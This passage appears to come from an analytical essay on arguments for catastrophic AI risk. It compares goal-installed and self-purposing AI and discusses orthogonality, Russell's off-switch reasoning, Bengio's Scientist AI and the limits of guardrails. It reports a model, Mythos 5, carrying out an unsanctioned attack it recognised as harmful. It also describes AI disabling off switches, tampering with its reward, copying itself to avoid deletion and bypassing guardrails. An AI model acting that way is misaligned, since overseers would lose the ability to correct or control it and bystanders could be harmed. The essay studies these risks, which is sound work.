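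Heylighen's example of a model completing a sentence about killing innocent people tests what the model says. Mythos 5 could pass that kind of test. When researchers asked whether its attack would do harm, it often answered correctly and then attacked anyway. People also sometimes act against the values they state, so an agent's statements alone are not enough to judge how it will behave.

A weaker version of the claim is consistent with these results. Most models in the grid world never attacked, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved no unsanctioned action, and several models in the shutdown tests nearly always complied. Heylighen concedes that a model is not guaranteed to choose the moral option. He describes one that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss, though he expects guardrails to prevent anything so obvious.

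The Mythos 5 incident also fits his prediction that harm will come from models that pursue their users' goals by bad means. He sees no sign that models want power for themselves. Mythos 5 was doing what its testers had asked, but by means they had not allowed. His confidence in guardrails is less convincing. Mythos 5 could already say that its attack would harm someone, so further moral training would have to change its behavior as well as its statements.

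## What self-maintenance does to the argument for catastrophic risk

The attack by Mythos 5 failed. The standard argument for catastrophe concerns AI capable enough to succeed, and it has four premises:

1. People will build very capable AI.
2. By default, its final goals will not be good for humans.
3. It will gain from surviving and from acquiring resources, including ones that people need.
4. People will not manage to correct it in time.
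5. Therefore, very capable AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

The table compares how well the premises hold for an AI with installed goals, like the irrigation controller, and for a self-purposing AI, like the colony.

| Premise | Goal-installed AI | Self-purposing AI |
|---|---|---|
| People build very capable AI | Likely, since companies are already trying | Doubtful, since nobody has built even a simple one |
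| Its final goals are not good for humans by default | Depends on how well developers specify the goals and train the system | True of survival, which does not depend on how humans fare |
| It gains from survival and resources | Usually, as a means to its goal | Yes, directly, though it may want a little or a lot |
| People cannot correct it in time | Depends on whether they find a bad goal before the AI can resist a change | More likely, since there may be no separate goal to change |

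Self-purposing AI looks better only on the first premise, and only because nobody knows how to make it. Heylighen doubts the first premise for any AI, if "very capable" means close to all-powerful. He argues that computing power helps more with coding than with societies, markets and the weather, which are partly unpredictable however clever the forecaster. No system could predict exactly who will commit a crime and when, because nobody has the data. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will be nearly omniscient, but it could be dangerous without being so, as Genghis Khan was.

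### What the orthogonality thesis contributes

The orthogonality thesis is relevant only to the second premise. Even if almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, it does not follow that people will build such an AI, that it will need their metal, or that they will fail to correct it.

The thesis supports even the second premise less than people often assume. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then reason as if it were likely. Showing that it is likely requires some reason to expect developers to miss the goals they aim for. One reason, which Bostrom gives, is that it would be easier to make an AI with the goal of counting sand than one with anything like human values.

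In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe two more. Developers may specify a goal badly, because nobody can write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Or they may specify it well, but the system may learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, if moist soil was dark in every field where the controller trained, it might learn to aim for dark soil, and then let a field of black peat dry out.

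The colony satisfies the second premise without any such mistake. Suppose the theorists of life proved that every highly intelligent machine must maintain itself and that no such machine can want paperclips. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but the argument for catastrophe could still be made with "its basic purpose will be its own survival" as the second premise. The third premise would be stronger, because survival would be the goal itself and not only a means to another goal.

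### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument depends on an ambiguity. (Vincent Müller is a philosopher, not the evolutionary biologist Viktor Müller. Cannon is the same person who proposes making AI more like humans.) They state the argument with only two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
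2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to think about what is worth doing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. Both premises may be true, but they don't jointly support the conclusion because they use "intelligence" in different senses.

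Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but is harmless because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that more electricity would help it win more often. But a machine that can think so far outside the game should also be able to consider whether winning is important. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a machine could think of killing its opponents but could not come to doubt its goal.

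In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could question its goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer that considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare the choices by how many paperclips each leads to, and will nearly always keep its goal. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer switched, and promised a mountain of paperclips if it did, but only because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

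Häggström treats moral beliefs in the same way. A machine that plays Go might use "bad" to mean "bad for winning at Go". In that sense, killing everyone is not bad if it makes no difference to the machine's games, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe otherwise. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care. Mythos 5 did something like this when it judged that its attack would harm someone and attacked anyway, although that does not show how a superintelligence would behave.

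Häggström's reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would make the agent act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute all three claims. He admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent's final goal can stay fixed, which the Tall Order would rule out.

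People would also need the moral truth to favour keeping them alive. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a world in which only pleasure matters. A superintelligence that acted on this truth might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. If each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of rescue by this route would be about 24%.

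The ability to question goals might make more difference to the colony than to the controller. Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and humans, like the colony, maintain themselves. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible because they don't clearly know their final goals, so they try one after another and are easy for other people to influence. The colony could have the same uncertainty, because nobody wrote down a purpose for it to consult. This gives some support to Vervaeke's hope of bringing up a machine to care about others. But others besides the farmer could influence the colony too, and it would still need metal and electricity while it reconsidered its goals.

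Häggström also considers an intermediate possibility, credited to Armstrong, that reflection might lead every agent to one of a few stable goals, depending on where it started. Developers of goal-installed AI would then only have to give it a starting goal close enough to a good stable one. The colony would start with survival as its goal, and if survival is one of the stable goals, reflection might never lead the colony to a different one.

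### Ways to correct each design

If the farmer finds maize dying around a wet sensor, the simplest remedy is to rewrite the controller's instructions. This works only while the controller cannot prevent it, because an agent with a fixed goal has reason to protect that goal. Developers therefore need to find their mistakes while a system is still too weak to resist correction.

They can also limit what the AI can do. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting its knowledge to one field, narrowing its range of actions, and letting it plan only a short way ahead. A controller that knows only about irrigation, can only open and close valves, and plans a week ahead is unlikely to take over the farm. Under the same limits, the colony would soon stop existing, because it has to find electricity, make parts and prepare for winter.

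Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about its objective and learns what people want by watching them. In a passage Cannon quotes, Russell expects such a machine to ask permission, act cautiously when its guidance is unclear, and let people switch it off.

For example, suppose the controller is considering opening a sluice. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the farmer would welcome this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would flood a neighbour, which would lose 20 points. The farmer knows which is true and would switch the controller off to prevent a flood.

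| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Open the sluice and disable the off switch | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Propose opening it and leave the switch alone | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The controller does best by leaving the farmer in charge. But if it were certain that the farmer would welcome the open sluice, it would score 10 whether or not it disabled the switch. It would then have a reason to disable the switch if there were any chance that the farmer would use it by mistake.

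The colony could also be uncertain about what is good for it, and might defer to a farmer who knew more about lightning or batteries, as a sensible patient defers to a doctor. But the farmer's decision to scrap it gives it no reason to think that being scrapped would help it survive. Uncertainty about what the farmer wants would not make it defer either, because satisfying the farmer is not its purpose.

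All these remedies can fail. Russell compares a badly specified objective to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. An AI might also tamper with its reward by taking control of the mechanism that supplies it. The controller might stop watering and give itself the highest possible score, and it would then have an incentive to keep that arrangement going. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that, where tampering is feasible, the best strategy for maximising reward is to tamper and stay in existence. An AI with installed goals that did this would have become much like the colony.

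Self-generated purposes avoid Midas's problem, because nobody gives the colony instructions that could be wrong. Kiefer also argues that motivation from within would avoid reward hacking, in which an AI gets its reward without doing what its designers intended. But people worry about badly specified goals because they can lead an AI to do things people don't want, and the colony could do such things without being given any goals.

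The remaining ways to influence the colony are upbringing, bargaining, dependence and containment. Upbringing has to succeed before the colony outgrows its teachers. Bargaining and dependence work only while it needs something that people can withhold. Containment, for example on an island without metal, works until the colony finds a way out. Developers can use versions of most of these on a goal-installed AI too, and they can also change its goal. While the colony was still small, its engineers could also scrap it and design the next one differently.

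### Whether anyone will build a self-purposing AI

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no program running on a digital computer can be autopoietic. In a cell, genes carry the instructions for making enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes, so the instructions help to build the machinery that carries them out. Computer engineers instead separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that the same hardware can run as many programs as possible. A program does not make its own chips or use any energy to persist. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works.

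Similarly, Soto and Sonnenschein argue that what a cell does is inseparable from the particular molecules it is made of, whereas people can make a working hammer from various substances.

Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate self-production, but thinks that any simulation of a living system would be incomplete. Building the real thing would require:

- a computer architecture that could give rise to goals of its own, which nobody knows how to design;
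- a way of computing that does not strictly separate software from hardware;
- materials much more flexible than any available now.

Jaeger does not expect anyone to meet these requirements soon, if ever, and predicts that any artificial general intelligence will come from a biology laboratory.

Part of this argument would not apply to the colony, because it would make its own hardware. Its machines would still run ordinary software on ordinary chips, so Jaeger would presumably deny that it was an agent in the way a cell is. But it would still meet Maturana and Varela's definition, and it could harm people, for example by taking a farmer's fence, whether or not it was an agent in Jaeger's sense.

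Jaeger also concludes that an autonomous general intelligence with goals at odds with ours is extremely unlikely to escape human control, and that the real dangers come from people's use of narrow AI. The argument about autopoiesis does not support conclusions this strong, because Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. By that definition, an AI with installed goals is not generally intelligent, however capable it becomes. Jaeger also expected AI to depend on people to affect the world. Mythos 5 needed people to give it an internet connection, but it then sent malicious code to a stranger's project without anyone asking it to.

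An AI could be dangerous without autopoiesis. Masumori and colleagues define lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence, which does not require making one's own parts. A program might do this by earning money to rent servers and copying itself elsewhere before anyone could delete it. Its tendency to persist could come from an instruction or from training, which would make it an AI with installed goals. But it would behave much like the colony when people tried to switch it off. Jaeger's argument makes a truly self-purposing AI less likely, but not this kind of program.

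Hossaini thinks machines with real agency could arise by design or by accident, and reports that engineers around the world are already developing machines that fuel themselves. Developers might also arrive at a self-maintaining machine gradually. The farmer would welcome a controller that recharged itself, and later one that replaced its own worn valves, and might never face a decision that looked like creating a new form of life.

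The danger a self-purposing AI would pose is separate from the chance that anyone will build one. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the two combine. Each probability in the first three rows assumes that someone has built the AI and that the statements in any rows above are true.

| | Goal-installed AI | Self-purposing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its final goals are not good for humans | 0.3 | 0.9 |
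| It seeks resources that people need | 0.5 | 1 |
| People fail to correct it in time | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Risk of catastrophe if someone builds it | 4.5% | 45% |
| Chance that someone builds it | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Overall risk | 4% | 0.9% |

Here self-purposing AI is ten times as dangerous as goal-installed AI once it exists, but it adds less than a quarter as much to the overall risk. It would add more only if the chance that someone builds it rose above 9%. A government choosing which danger to work on first should compare their contributions to the overall risk. A developer deciding whether to build a self-purposing AI should look at the 45%, since that decision settles whether the machine exists. Building it also wouldn't remove the risk from goal-installed AI unless people stopped using goal-installed AI, which is hard to imagine while it is so useful.

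### AI that does not pursue goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a third option, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The farmer could ask how likely the maize is to survive if the north valve stays shut until August, and then decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues hope the system would speed up science, including research on how to build more capable AI safely.

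If the design worked, the second and third premises would not apply to it. A system without goals cannot have bad goals, and it gains nothing from preventing a shutdown. But a forecaster can affect what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the system's training objective independent of its effects on the world, and ask it to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They expect more computing power to bring this system's answers closer to the correct probabilities. By contrast, they cite experiments in which present AI systems became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

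Such a system would be easy to turn back into an agent. A short program could query it every minute for the valve setting most likely to keep the soil moist, then set the valve accordingly. The result would be another irrigation controller with an installed goal, and many customers would prefer it to a machine that only answered questions.

Heylighen's theory suggests a different objection, that a system with no stake in the world could not learn enough about it. He argues that collecting useful data takes physical interaction guided by values, and that no AI could do this alone, however much computing power it had. He thinks people do this best together, with help from AI and scientific instruments. A Scientist AI would fit that arrangement well, since it could design an experiment and leave people to decide whether it was worth doing.

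Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent on a long task. Even with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per action, an agent that took 1,000 actions just under the limit would have nearly a 10% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

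A guardrail also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. The farmer could wire the controller's valves so that they open only with the guardrail's approval. But the colony makes its own parts, so it could make a valve without that wiring.
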